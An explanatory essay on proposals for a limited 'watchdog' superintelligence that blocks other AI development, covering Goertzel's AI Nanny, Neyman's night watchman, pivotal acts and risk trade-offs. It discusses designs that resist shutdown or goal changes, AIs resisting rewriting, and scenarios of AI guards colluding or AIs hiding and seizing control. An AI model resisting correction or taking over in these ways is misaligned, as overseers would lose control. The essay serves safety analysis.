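# Proposals for a limited superintelligence that blocks other AI development

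## What a watchdog AI is and where the idea comes from

A watchdog AI is a proposed artificial intelligence that would prevent anyone from building a dangerous superintelligence and otherwise leave the world alone. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built a watchdog AI. The idea appears in essays, forum debates and a handful of papers, most of them from 2011 or later.

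If a company filled a warehouse with AI chips and began to train a model that could soon outwit every human institution, a watchdog AI would detect the project, stop it and go back to watching for others. It would not run the company, set taxes, settle a border dispute or cure a disease, though it might well be able to. The physicist Max Tegmark described this arrangement in his 2017 book *Life 3.0* as one of twelve ways a future with advanced AI might turn out, and called it the "Gatekeeper". The Future of Life Institute's *Summary of 12 AI Aftermath Scenarios* describes the Gatekeeper as a superintelligent AI that keeps anyone from building a second one and interferes no more than that requires.

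The idea of a watchdog AI appeals to people who worry that developers will be able to build a superintelligence before they can align one, which means getting it to pursue the goals its makers intend, even in situations nobody tested. If that happens, one careful developer's restraint won't protect anyone from another developer who goes ahead. A watchdog AI would hold all developers back while people work out what to do.

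An AI is corrigible if it lets its authorised overseers correct it, change its goals or shut it down. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2026 machine-learning paper, defines a corrigible goal as one that allows changes people request through designated channels. Most goals don't meet this condition. An AI built to collect stamps expects fewer stamps if someone rewrites it to collect bottle caps, so it has a reason to prevent the rewriting, even though nobody built it to want to survive.

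A bounded AI is limited in its goals, scope or effort, so that it can do its task without reshaping everything else. The limit on effort is the least obvious. An AI told to paint a car pink could finish in an hour. But if its goal is to make the probability of a pink car as high as possible, it can always gain a little more by adding cameras to check the paint, guards to protect it, and computers to think about what might go wrong. Arbital's *Limited AGI* therefore calls for a system that tries to do only a bounded amount at every level of its internal organisation. (Arbital is a wiki where the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set out much of this vocabulary. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.) The hope, Yudkowsky writes, is that a job of limited scope may need only limited material and cognitive powers.

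### Sovereign AI and task AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "sovereign" for a superintelligence that pursues the good on its own judgement, which is one way a superintelligence might be safe. Its makers would have to get its values right once, and it would then act without waiting for orders. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* explains that a sovereign would treat a command only as evidence of what the speaker wants, and that someone could reprogram it only if the best version of that person truly wanted to. The post concludes that such an AI would be pretty great, but that nobody realistically expects to get one on the first try.

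A task AI does jobs that people give it, one at a time. Each job has an end, and the AI can ask questions before and during the work. Its makers also have less to explain. To request a cure for cancer, they must convey what counts as a cure and that patients should survive the treatment. This is hard, but much easier than fully describing everything worth wanting. The drawback is that whoever gives orders to a very capable task AI holds a dangerous amount of power, and may be tempted to misuse it, for as long as the AI keeps working.

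A watchdog AI fits neither description. Its aim is narrow, like a task AI's, but its job never ends, because if one laboratory gives up this year, another may try next year. The best-known designs also limit the builders' power to shut the system down or change its goals. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, gives the AI a strong inhibition against changing its preprogrammed goals. Neyman (2025), in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, would have it prevent attempts to shut it down or modify its aims, except through procedures agreed in advance. The reason is presumably that if the builders can redirect the system at will, so can anyone who steals their passwords or threatens their families, and a rival who wants to build a superintelligence need only capture the watchdog first.

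So the system has a sovereign's independence without the good judgement that was the whole case for trusting a sovereign. A sovereign with good values would notice that its original instructions had gone wrong and would do what people meant. A watchdog AI could keep enforcing a badly written mandate (the list of what it must prevent and what it must leave alone), whereas the operators of a task AI could at least withdraw the order. Goertzel and Neyman both saw this problem and left some way for people to object or make changes, though it is harder to judge how much those provisions would help.

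### What counts as a pivotal act

Much of the argument about watchdog AIs involves another of Yudkowsky's terms, "pivotal act". Arbital's *Pivotal act* reserves the term for actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later".

The bar is deliberately high, and the entry marks the term as guarded, meaning that people should refuse to stretch it. The worry is that stretching it allows a particular kind of self-deception. Suppose a funder who fears human extinction offers grants for AI safety, and a researcher writes about driverless vehicles and unemployment among truckers because that paper is feasible to finish. Asked how it relates to extinction, the researcher argues that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile to each other, and that hostile countries will find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Even if every step is correct, the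 paper is only one small influence among the many that affect international relations, and it leaves the danger unchanged.

Arbital counts as pivotal an AI that scans fifty human researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. The researchers would do about 190 years of work in a week. They might still fail to solve alignment, but they would have a large speed advantage over the rest of the world, and these software researchers would not exist without the AI.

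The entry lists a cure for cancer and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis among the events that would leave the AI problem unresolved, so neither qualifies for the label, however famous or difficult it is.

"Pivotal" at first described both good and bad events, so researchers could speak of a "pivotal catastrophe". But they kept needing a short term for the good events alone, and by late 2021 "pivotal act" meant only a good event that secures a win or makes one much more likely. The bad events are now called "existential catastrophes". A narrower sense of "pivotal act" developed alongside this one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky works, published a series of debates from that period and describes pivotal acts in its index to them as, in particular, actions that prevent any future AGI from destroying the world. A watchdog AI directly fits this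 narrower sense, while making people far more intelligent, which Arbital also lists as a potential pivotal act, fits it only indirectly.

Whether a watchdog AI would be a *good* event is a separate question, which Arbital illustrates with a deck of cards. The aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for hostile, and the many other cards are ordinary AI products such as chess programs and voice assistants. Dealing continues through any number of ordinary cards until an ace appears or some other card stops the game. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal. A card that improved the odds of red by a single percentage point, from even to 51%, would be well worth having but too small a change to count as pivotal, and one that slowed the dealing by 1% would matter very little. The joker prevents anyone from ever drawing an ace. Arbital classes it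 as definitely significant on the largest scale, but not necessarily good.

A permanent watchdog AI would prevent hostile superintelligences, but it may also block safe ones and whatever they could have done for people. Arbital's list of potential pivotal acts includes preventing all hostile superintelligences, though ideally only temporarily and with acceptable collateral damage.

A temporary watchdog AI delays AI development, but if nothing else has changed when development resumes, the danger is the same as before. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a forum post from 2022, criticizes the use of the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. One reply argues that a delay can qualify if a second plan uses the time to achieve a lasting win. If that plan works whenever humanity survives six years past the first AGI, then a six-year delay is enough. This seems right,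 and it means that whether a temporary watchdog AI is pivotal depends on what people do during the delay as well as on how well it enforces the delay.

### One act, a standing guard, or many institutions

Arbital's definition does not require a pivotal act to be sudden, forcible or the work of a single developer. In debate, people usually take the phrase to imply all three, and so they apply objections to one kind of plan to a quite different one. It helps to distinguish between a one-time act, a standing guard and a process that many institutions share.

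The usual example of a one-time act is "melt all GPUs" (the chips on which developers train most large AI models). It comes from a September 2021 dialogue between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, a more optimistic AI researcher. Yudkowsky expected that, in the best case, only a very few actors would have AGI for a period of three months to two years. Somebody would have to "flip the gameboard" in that period, for example with an AI that builds self-replicating microscopic machines and uses them only to destroy those chips. Yudkowsky said explicitly that this example was a stand-in for another act, which he did not name and which would be easier to align. The example conveys roughly how much power a sufficient act takes and how far outside acceptable politics it lies.

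Taken literally, the example also shows a weakness of acting only once, because people would make more chips. To maintain the effect, the AI would have to keep destroying them and withstand everyone who wanted it to stop, which would make it a standing guard.

The term "watchdog AI" properly refers to an AI that stays in operation as a guard, such as Goertzel's AI Nanny or Neyman's night watchman. Unlike an AI that acts and then shuts down, it must keep interpreting its task correctly for years or centuries as the world changes and capable people try to deceive or disable it.

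A pivotal process reaches the same kind of result through separate measures by different institutions. Some states might track the sale of AI chips, others might inspect data centres, and companies might build the means to halt a runaway system. The process doesn't require a superintelligence, but parties that distrust one another must agree on measures that together provide real protection. Arbital lists a unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies as only a borderline case of an astronomically significant event.

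Some researchers would rather drop the term "pivotal act". In the comments on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, Jan Kulveit argues that it puts an artificial break in the range of possible actions and encourages heroics. He points out that engineers make nuclear power plants safe mostly through layers of defence that keep failures from spreading, and only rarely through one dramatic intervention. Rob Bensinger replies that a general rule about complex systems can't settle whether AGI is an exception to it. Both have a point, but Kulveit's comparison is a stronger objection to a one-time act than to a watchdog AI, which is closer to a permanent safety system but provides only a single layer of defence.

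### A short history

- In 2005 Bostrom, in *What is a Singleton?*, wrote up remarks from 2002 about a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, and suggested that a superintelligent machine in that role might be a "subtle enforcer" of a few background conditions.
- In 2011 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed the AI Nanny, a mildly superhuman system that would keep the planet under control for up to 200 years and then give way to a more intelligent successor.
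- Goertzel (2012), in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, took the idea into an academic journal and considered a version that would hold off runaway machine intelligence for ever.
- From 2015 Yudkowsky's Arbital pages supplied the terms "pivotal act" and "task AGI".
- MIRI's dialogues, which began in September 2021 and closed with Shah and Yudkowsky (2022), in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, spread those terms well beyond the people who had read the definitions.
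- In April 2022 Critch, in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, objected to AI developers planning to shut down their competitors by force, and in June followed this with the alternative of a pivotal process.
- In July 2025 Eric Neyman, who works on alignment, proposed the night-watchman ASI (artificial superintelligence), named after the minimal state of political theory, and learned afterwards that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had been thinking about a very similar idea in 2022 under essentially the same name.

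These proposals are similar but rest on different assumptions about how much alignment can be taken for granted. Goertzel assumes that an AI Nanny is significantly easier to build than an AI that could safely launch unlimited self-improvement. *Nanny AI*, by TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg, reports that Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disputed this early on, arguing that the makers of a safe nanny would have to solve most, if not all, of the same problems. Yudkowsky looks for the least demanding act that would still be enough, because he expects that an AI capable of even this will be extremely hard to align. Neyman starts from a world in which developers have basically worked out how to build AIs they can trust, and the remaining danger comes from what countries and small groups might do with them.

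## Testing whether other AI projects must be stopped

Even a watchdog AI that worked would give one machine power over every laboratory on Earth. Its supporters therefore have to show that somebody must stop other AI projects and that no milder measure would be enough. Goertzel gives the most explicit argument. The first five premises below are his, and the last two are additions because his conclusion doesn't follow without them.

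1. Nobody can practicably halt the exponential advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. People become less and less able to monitor technology around the world and head off disasters.
4. An AI Nanny is significantly easier to build than a technology that would very probably bring about a good Singularity (the upheaval Goertzel expects from runaway technological progress).
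5. A permanent or very long restriction on new technology is undesirable.
6. Once one dangerous project succeeds, the rest of the world can't contain it.
7. A watchdog AI removes more danger than it adds.

Goertzel considers his four empirical premises likely but uncertain, and he concludes only that trying to build an AI Nanny is "probably a good idea". His dislike of a long restriction is a value judgement, which explains why he wants the AI Nanny to retire eventually but has little bearing on whether anyone needs one now.

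### Holding dangerous technology back

Because countries are rivals, Goertzel doubts that restraint can work. If the United States gave up AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, he argues, China and Russia would probably see an opportunity rather than an example to follow. To show how destructive power spreads, he imagines a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young people with scientific training teaming up with terrorists, and asks what they could do today and after another couple of decades of progress.

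This is a good argument against trying to stop technology as a whole, which hardly anyone proposes. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, agrees that stopping all technology would require something close to an end to inventive activity everywhere, and adds that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. But he thinks people can sensibly forgo a few especially dangerous lines of research, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, and can try to develop protective technologies before destructive ones arrive. A watchdog AI would enforce such a narrow ban. So its supporters need a narrower premise than Goertzel's, namely that nobody could enforce a ban on dangerous superintelligence by ordinary means such as treaties.

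Bostrom's paper treats the spread of destructive power more carefully than Goertzel's essay does. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), and a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The atomic bomb was a grey ball because it takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. If a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough, closing every physics department would not have kept the method secret.

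Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough away from its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines that condition by three features. States can't reliably detect and stop individuals who plan something terrible. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when their security is at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade.

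Two of the vulnerabilities in Bostrom's typology bear most directly on AI. In an "easy nukes" world, mass destruction becomes so easy that somebody among billions of people will choose it. In a "safe first strike" world, only a few powerful actors can do the damage, but they have strong incentives to. Bostrom names AI among the technologies that might create the second kind of world. He also describes a version in which nobody wants destruction. Suppose the Manhattan Project's scientists had calculated a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten more years to be sure. They might have tested the bomb anyway, for fear that Germany would build one first. Developers racing to build a superintelligence they may not be able to control are in much the same position.

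An "easy nukes" world needs extremely reliable policing of individuals, and a "safe first strike" world needs an authority that can restrain states. A watchdog AI would provide both, at least for AI, which is one reason it appeals to people who take the hypothesis seriously.

Supporters of these proposals who rely on the vulnerable world hypothesis may be taking more from it than it supports. Bostrom regards its truth as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns of the downsides of relying too heavily on governance. Even if some technology would devastate civilization by default, that technology may not be AI. Bostrom's definition of devastation also includes disasters short of extinction, whereas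 a superintelligence that fails while guarding the whole world could kill everyone. A person could therefore accept the hypothesis and still reject a remedy whose failures are worse than the disaster it prevents.

Bostrom's argument about timing is stronger. Waiting until a danger is plain may leave too little time to prevent it. The superpowers openly acknowledged the risk of nuclear annihilation for decades but achieved only limited disarmament. With some discoveries, he warns, the time between the first clear sign of danger and the disaster could be hours or days. Anyone who wants a worldwide safeguard in place by then has to start years earlier, on weaker evidence than they would like.

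### Whether the first attacker would win

The argument so far is mostly about how dangerous projects arise, not whether others could contain one. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), Seth Herd, who works on alignment, argues that they probably couldn't, even if developers learn to control their AIs. He expects the first very capable AIs to follow their owners' orders, because this looks easier than giving an AI good values and because people who run AI projects like power. If progress is fairly gradual, he thinks, no owner will have a quick and safe way to stop the others, so controllable AIs will spread and soon be able to improve themselves. Eventually somebody will order one to hide, build factories out of sight, become more intelligent, develop new weapons and take over.

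Herd thinks that whoever attacks first probably wins, since setting off explosions by surprise is easier than preventing them. He likens the situation to a one-time prisoner's dilemma with a growing number of players. In such a game, each player does better by attacking, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if nobody attacked.

A commenter on Herd's post objected that if the first attack wins, a decent actor could strike first and prevent all later attacks. If that is too hard, the commenter argued, a malicious attacker couldn't suppress rivals either. Herd agreed that both tasks require the same capabilities. He replied that a feasible act may still be difficult and bloody, and that scrupulous people will hesitate over it while the worst actor goes ahead.

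Attack can be easy in a world where peaceful suppression is very hard. An attacker only has to win, even if it leaves the world in ruins, while a watchdog AI has to stop its rivals and leave everyone else unharmed. This difference answers the objection to Herd's argument, but it should worry anyone who wants to build a watchdog AI, because the conditions that make one seem necessary may also make installing it violent.

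Herd lists several possible solutions. A few owners with similar values might act together to stop further projects. Nuclear deterrence, combined with nonproliferation agreements, has held so far, though with only nine nuclear powers. A loose coalition of AIs and their owners might monitor everyone else. After discussing these with readers, he concluded that the world could survive with a handful of superintelligences under a few governments, but not indefinitely. He also came to expect that the first groups to control such AIs would try to stop the rest before the technology spread, even at considerable risk.

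He may be applying the wrong game-theoretic model to the years before that. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race between states to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint to winning and races only because it fears that the other side will. Inspections and reassurance can solve this problem, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side would still gain by cheating. Restraint is preferable because a race raises the risks of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI and of undermining liberal democracy, so even the winner may regret it.

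Herd's scenario starts later, after developers have solved alignment. By then the fear of losing control, one of the best reasons not to race, has mostly gone. Both accounts could be right about their own period. If so, states are more likely to agree on restraint before anyone knows how to control a superintelligence than afterwards.

### Holding a few bad actors in check

How far Herd's conclusion holds depends largely on the offence-defence balance, which is how difficult it is to attack successfully compared with defending against an attack. If defence is easy, a hostile AI is a serious threat that many well-defended actors can contain, but if attack is easy, one hostile AI may be enough to ruin everyone.

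The balance depends on technical details and can shift quickly. Bostrom gives the example of missile submarines. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had a reasonably secure ability to retaliate after a surprise nuclear attack, partly because neither could expect to destroy all the other's submarines at once. A first strike therefore offered little safety. An easy way to track submarines might have changed that, even if neither country had become more aggressive.

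In a footnote, Herd quotes Eli Tyre, another writer on AI risk, on the conditions under which somebody would have to act pre-emptively. War between AIs must be decided by a weapon that favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and somebody must be able to develop and deploy that weapon cheaply or quietly. Tyre thinks these conditions are likely to hold because of adverse selection. Attackers can search all the possible weapons for one that meets the conditions, so good defences in most fields don't help much if one field remains vulnerable.

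The programmer Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is more hopeful. *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024) describes his proposal to speed up technologies that protect people, such as new vaccine platforms and resilient communications, rather than slow or pause AI. If this works, many actors can have powerful AI and still survive one another's mistakes.

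Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the AI 2027 forecast, answered Buterin in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). He thinks the world may be able to tolerate misaligned AIs as long as they are weaker, but that the most powerful AIs at any time have to be aligned. This seems a more useful test than counting good and bad actors. A thousand defended companies offer little protection against one hidden project far ahead of them, while defenders with a good lead can tolerate many hostile projects. Herd's attacker wins by getting ahead in secret, so how long a project can stay hidden matters as much as how well everyone else has prepared.

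*The Polarity Problem* addresses the same dispute with a thought experiment. If each superintelligence has a 10% chance of being aligned, a world with only one has roughly a 10% chance of being safe. In a world with many, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side. That could be enough if they form a critical mass, or if people can gain influence by joining a coalition, as small states do.

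The result depends heavily on the size of that critical mass. If ten superintelligences each have an independent 10% chance of being aligned, and one aligned superintelligence is enough to protect people, their chance of survival is 65%, compared with 10% if there were only one superintelligence. If two are needed, the chance is 26%. If three are needed, it is 7%, which is worse than relying on a single system. Assuming independence is also generous, because developers who use the same methods will tend to succeed or fail together. If the ten superintelligences are always either all aligned or all misaligned, they provide no more safety than one.

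### Whether only a superintelligence can stop a superintelligence

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith names one assumption in this debate "Need SI-agent to stop SI-agent". An SI-agent is a superintelligence that makes long-term plans and acts on them. The assumption is that only another SI-agent can prevent an SI-agent from having a decisive strategic advantage, which is roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if the AI tries. Carlsmith calls the hypothesis plausible but not clearly true.

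He gives the reasoning in a companion essay. To keep out a superintelligent hacker, you might need a superintelligence in charge of cybersecurity. To supervise an assistant whose behaviour you can't understand, you might need a second AI that can. To resist an army run by AI, you might need one of your own. But Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, also gives four reasons for doubt:

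- AI systems that aren't agents could do some of the work. A program that finds security flaws doesn't need goals of its own.
- So could tools that involve no AI, especially if people can check that they work as intended.
- Some kinds of protection may strongly favour the defender, so that a weaker party can hold off a stronger one.
- People can help too, including, in more exotic futures, people with enhanced abilities or human minds running as software.

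On balance, he still thinks that if AI development does not slow down, people will probably need powerful AI agents to restrain other powerful AI agents.

Even if that's right, the world could use several guards, none of them strong enough to take over alone. But the guards could overpower everyone if they joined forces. Carlsmith points out that they wouldn't necessarily do so, since they might lack a private channel for planning. He thinks blocking such channels could be an important defence against AIs that are only somewhat superhuman, but would be difficult against highly superintelligent ones. The guards might also turn on people without planning it together. A war or natural disaster could give many AIs an opening at once, and if one rebelled, others might join in the hope of sharing the spoils.

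Relying on a single watchdog AI avoids the problem of guards conspiring, but a watchdog strong enough to suppress every rival would probably be able, by design, to take over the world without help. Carlsmith urges people to make sure that no AI is ever in that position. A coordinated takeover by several guards requires all the AIs whose help it needs to go wrong, while a takeover by a watchdog AI requires only one to go wrong. So even if the hypothesis is true, it supports having superintelligent guards of some sort but doesn't settle whether there should be one or many.

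If the hypothesis is false, the case for a watchdog AI is much weaker, because people could restrain a superintelligence with safeguards that have no motives of their own. Carlsmith notes that these safeguards would make a takeover less likely to succeed, and that an AI that expected to fail would be less likely to try.

### Weighing the danger removed against the danger added

The remaining premise is that a watchdog AI removes more danger than it adds. A calculation with illustrative inputs shows how much depends on it.

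Suppose ten projects each have an independent 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of ten safe years is then 0.98^100, or about 13%. Suppose also that a watchdog AI has a 20% chance of failing catastrophically, but otherwise cuts each project's yearly risk by 95%, to 0.1%. If it works, the chance of ten safe years is about 90%. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it works gives an overall chance of about 72%. On these numbers, people should want the watchdog AI despite the 20% chance that it causes a catastrophe itself.

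If each project's yearly risk is only 0.1% without a watchdog AI, the world has about a 90% chance of ten safe years. Adding the same watchdog lowers this to about 80%, because it removes little risk and adds more of its own.

The break-even failure rate is the chance of catastrophic failure at which building the watchdog AI makes no difference to the odds of survival. It is about 85% in the first case and 9% in the second. The rate is approximately 1 − e^(−x), where x is the average number of catastrophes the watchdog AI would prevent over the period, counting each one separately. To calculate x, multiply the number of projects by the number of years, each project's yearly risk, and the share of that risk the watchdog AI removes. The result is 1.9 in the first case and 0.095 in the second.

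The table adds three variations, always with a watchdog AI that fails 20% of the time and otherwise removes 95% of whatever hazard remains.

| Situation | Ten safe years without it | Ten safe years with it | Break-even failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent projects, 2% a year each | 13% | 72% | 85% |
| Ten independent projects, 0.1% a year each | 90% | 80% | 9% |
| Three independent projects, 2% a year each | 55% | 78% | 44% |
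| Ten projects at 2% that all fail together or not at all | 82% | 79% | 17% |
| Ten independent projects at 2%, where defenders stop nine in ten catastrophes | 82% | 79% | 17% |

The watchdog AI's value depends heavily on whether the projects' risks are independent. If all ten projects share the same flaws, they amount to one gamble a year instead of ten, and the watchdog, which is very valuable in the first row, does slight harm. Good defences have nearly the same effect. Much of the disagreement between Herd and the defenders of a world with many actors is therefore about which row best describes the real world.

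The inputs also affect one another. If alignment is hard, the ten projects are dangerous, but so is the watchdog AI. The case for building one is strongest when rival projects are dangerous for reasons that don't apply to it, such as malice or haste, or when its limited task makes it much easier to align. Goertzel relies on the second of these. He argues that keeping an AI's goals stable while it radically improves itself raises very thorny philosophical and technical problems, whereas an AI Nanny is "merely" a huge and difficult engineering project. Even if he's right, an AI Nanny could still fail far more than 9% of the time.

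The length of the period also matters. Over a century, even a yearly risk of 0.1% for each of ten projects leaves only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The watchdog AI would raise this to 76% if its 20% chance of failure applied only on the day it started, but it could go wrong at any time during the century.

If there are other ways to reduce the hazard, the watchdog AI should also be compared with those rather than with doing nothing. In the first case, a treaty that removed 85% of the hazard and added no new danger would give a 74% chance of ten safe years, slightly better than the watchdog AI.

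### Which inputs evidence can inform

Direct evidence about the yearly hazard is poor. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) cites a survey of machine-learning experts in which over half gave at least a 10% chance that human inability to control AI will cause extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. A total risk of 10% spread over ten projects and ten years is about 0.1% per project per year. At that rate, the example watchdog AI does more harm than good. But 10% was the minimum for those respondents, and their estimates weren't limited to ten years, so the survey doesn't show which row of the table is most accurate. It does suggest that a person can be seriously worried about AI and still have no reason to want a watchdog AI with a 20% chance of failure.

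People can count the developers with enough computing power to matter and check how far they depend on the same training methods and safety techniques. They can also measure the offence-defence balance in particular fields, for example by comparing how quickly attackers exploit a software flaw with how quickly defenders repair it. Such measurements cover only existing weapons, while Herd's attacker would use a superintelligence to invent new ones. A good record of defence in cybersecurity or medicine therefore counts against his argument without refuting it.

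Nobody has built a watchdog AI, so estimates of how much of the hazard it would remove are mostly guesswork. Exercises in which one team hides a training run and another looks for it could at least show how hard detection is.

Developers can partly test how likely the limited superintelligence is to fail. Carlsmith observes that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that closely enough resemble the real ones. Developers could test whether a weaker system keeps to a narrow task or recognises a forged order. But an AI may resist attempts to discover its real goals, and no safe rehearsal can fully reproduce the moment when people can no longer switch it off.

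## Deciding what the system should prevent

How much danger a watchdog AI removes depends on what its builders tell it to prevent. Tegmark's Gatekeeper has one of the shortest mandates, since it only has to prevent a second superintelligence. In Conn's summary of the result, in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (2017), robots slightly less intelligent than humans become common and some people merge with machines, but technological progress is "forever stymied". The mandate doesn't cover engineered pandemics or nuclear war, which could kill most people without any superintelligence. Goertzel and Neyman have each drafted a longer mandate.

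### Two detailed mandates

Goertzel imagines an AI Nanny about as far above humans as humans are above apes, which he considers only mildly superhuman. It would watch the world through online and offline surveillance systems and control a huge force of robots, as well as robot factories, self-driving cars and home automation.

The system's main protective duty is to stop anyone from developing a technology that could keep it from achieving its other goals. Several of those goals restrain the system itself. It would resist changes to its goals, and it would have strong inhibitions against raising its intelligence rapidly and against doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would also have to keep an open mind when thoughtful people suggest that it has misunderstood its goals. Another goal is the handover within 200 years.

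The AI Nanny must also help to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of food, water, housing and computers. A system that only guards against threats may have nothing to do on most days, but one responsible for ending hunger has work everywhere, every day, and can always use more land and machinery. The welfare duties help Goertzel answer the complaint that people may have to wait many decades for the AI Nanny to step aside. He replies that they won't die in the meantime and will be having a pretty good time. Without these duties, the AI Nanny would be easier to specify, but people would go on dying of diseases that a more advanced AI might have cured.

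*First human upload as AI Nanny* argues that Goertzel's version would still be superintelligent and hard to control, and looks for the simplest and safest AI that could serve as a nanny. It suggests a human mind running as software, which would differ less from people. Even this simpler nanny would control robots and speed up medical research.

In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman starts from the minimal state that the philosopher Robert Nozick popularised. Such a state protects people from violence and theft, and stops anyone else from gathering enough force to prevent this. Neyman's proposed superintelligence, the night watchman, would do the same among countries. It would prevent invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism, and leave ordinary murders to national police. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the night watchman would first tell Russia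 that the invasion would fail. If Russia went ahead, the night watchman would destroy the Russian weapons without injuring anyone. It would also stop training runs that might produce a rival superintelligence, or audit the rival to ensure that it would respect the same rules.

Other duties are meant to prevent lock-in, or decisions that nobody can later undo. Neyman's mandate would bar countries from claiming large parts of space for now. He imagines a treaty in 1700 in which England gave the other great powers Canada in exchange for the rest of the Milky Way. People today would reject it, because the governments that signed it didn't speak for later generations and had no idea how much they were giving up. The night watchman would also try to keep AI-enforced dictatorships from becoming permanent and stop countries from using extortion in negotiations. One commenter likens Neyman's proposal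 to the "Security Services" in a technical report by Eric Drexler.

| | Goertzel's AI Nanny | Neyman's night watchman |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protect people from their own technology while they work out how to reach a good Singularity | Keep the peace while people decide what should come next |
| Duties | Block threatening technologies; help end disease, involuntary death and scarcity | Prevent invasions, mass killing, rival superintelligences, early claims to space, other lock-in and extortion |
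| Ceiling | No stated level, but nothing that threatens its task; its own intelligence may rise only slowly | Rises as the night watchman improves itself |
| Surveillance | Worldwide, online and physical | As little as the task allows |
| Force | Robots, factories, vehicles and building systems | Warnings first, then destruction of weapons without injuring people |
| Lifetime | Up to 200 years, with the option of a second term | No fixed end |
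| Means of change | Resists changes to its goals, but listens to claims that it has misread them | Procedures agreed in advance, probably requiring a consensus of the major powers |

One commenter thinks Neyman's mandate covers too much. The commenter argues that no major nation would give up invasion as a last resort, and that the rule about space is unnecessary because later powers would ignore an absurd old claim. Most of the world ignored the Treaty of Tordesillas, in which Spain and Portugal divided up newly explored lands. But other countries could ignore that treaty because they had ships and guns. If the night watchman stops everyone from fighting, nobody can overturn a bad claim by force, so whoever reaches a resource first may keep it forever. Another commenter points out that war is now the last resort when talks fail, so a mandate that bans war has to provide another way to settle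 disputes. Existing property rights might be enough on Earth, but nobody has any in space.

A peacekeeping duty tends to bring other duties with it, so there is good reason to leave it out if people can prevent war in some other way. Neyman includes it partly because a country that is losing the AI race might start a nuclear war rather than let an enemy win. But a watchdog AI that held every country, including the leader, to the same limit on AI would remove much of that motive without having to settle anything else.

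### Fixed and rising ceilings

A fixed ceiling never moves. A rising ceiling moves up as the watchdog AI becomes more capable and can safely supervise more capable systems.

Safety depends largely on how far the ceiling is below the watchdog AI's own capability. Goertzel responds to the objection that the AI Nanny might not recognise a technology smarter than itself in time to stop it. He compares the AI Nanny to a highly intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps. The comparison is reassuring if the people being supervised have only human abilities, but much less so if the mandate lets them use AI systems nearly as capable as the AI Nanny. A safe ceiling therefore has to be well below the watchdog AI's capability, though nobody knows how far.

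With a fixed ceiling, the watchdog AI never has to become more intelligent, so its makers can test the same system they will rely on. But they have to choose the level in advance. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, the speaker presenting a proposed treaty says "we also don't know where the line is" and gives this as a reason to stop soon rather than continue to the edge. Governments can amend a treaty if they find they have set the limit too low, but if a watchdog AI enforces a permanent ceiling, people lose every medicine and discovery that would require AI above it.

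A fixed ceiling can also fail even if no single system crosses it. Salib notes that people could run millions of human-level AIs and let them coordinate freely, so that together they amount to a superintelligence. A limit on each model would not prevent this, so the mandate would also have to limit how many AIs can work together or how much computing power anyone may use. Either rule would affect far more of the economy than a ban on a few giant models.

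Neyman would raise the limit on AI capability over time, because countries may want powerful AI and could refuse a mandate that permanently denies it to them. The night watchman would improve itself, or build more powerful versions of itself, and then allow others to build AIs that it could now supervise. He is unsure where it would get the resources, but suggests that it could earn them in the world economy.

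If the ceiling on permitted AI capabilities rises over time, the proposal depends on the watchdog AI keeping its goals through every upgrade. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as essentially the same problem as an agent building a successor that shares its goals. Both are hard to guarantee if the agent can't specify its goals exactly.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, face this problem in asking how the United States could assure its adversaries that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One option is an AI that refuses to help with such an attack or to help build any successor without the same restrictions. If this works at every step, each generation passes the restrictions on to the next. They expect this to be extremely difficult, and warn that the same technique could make badly chosen or malicious principles permanent.

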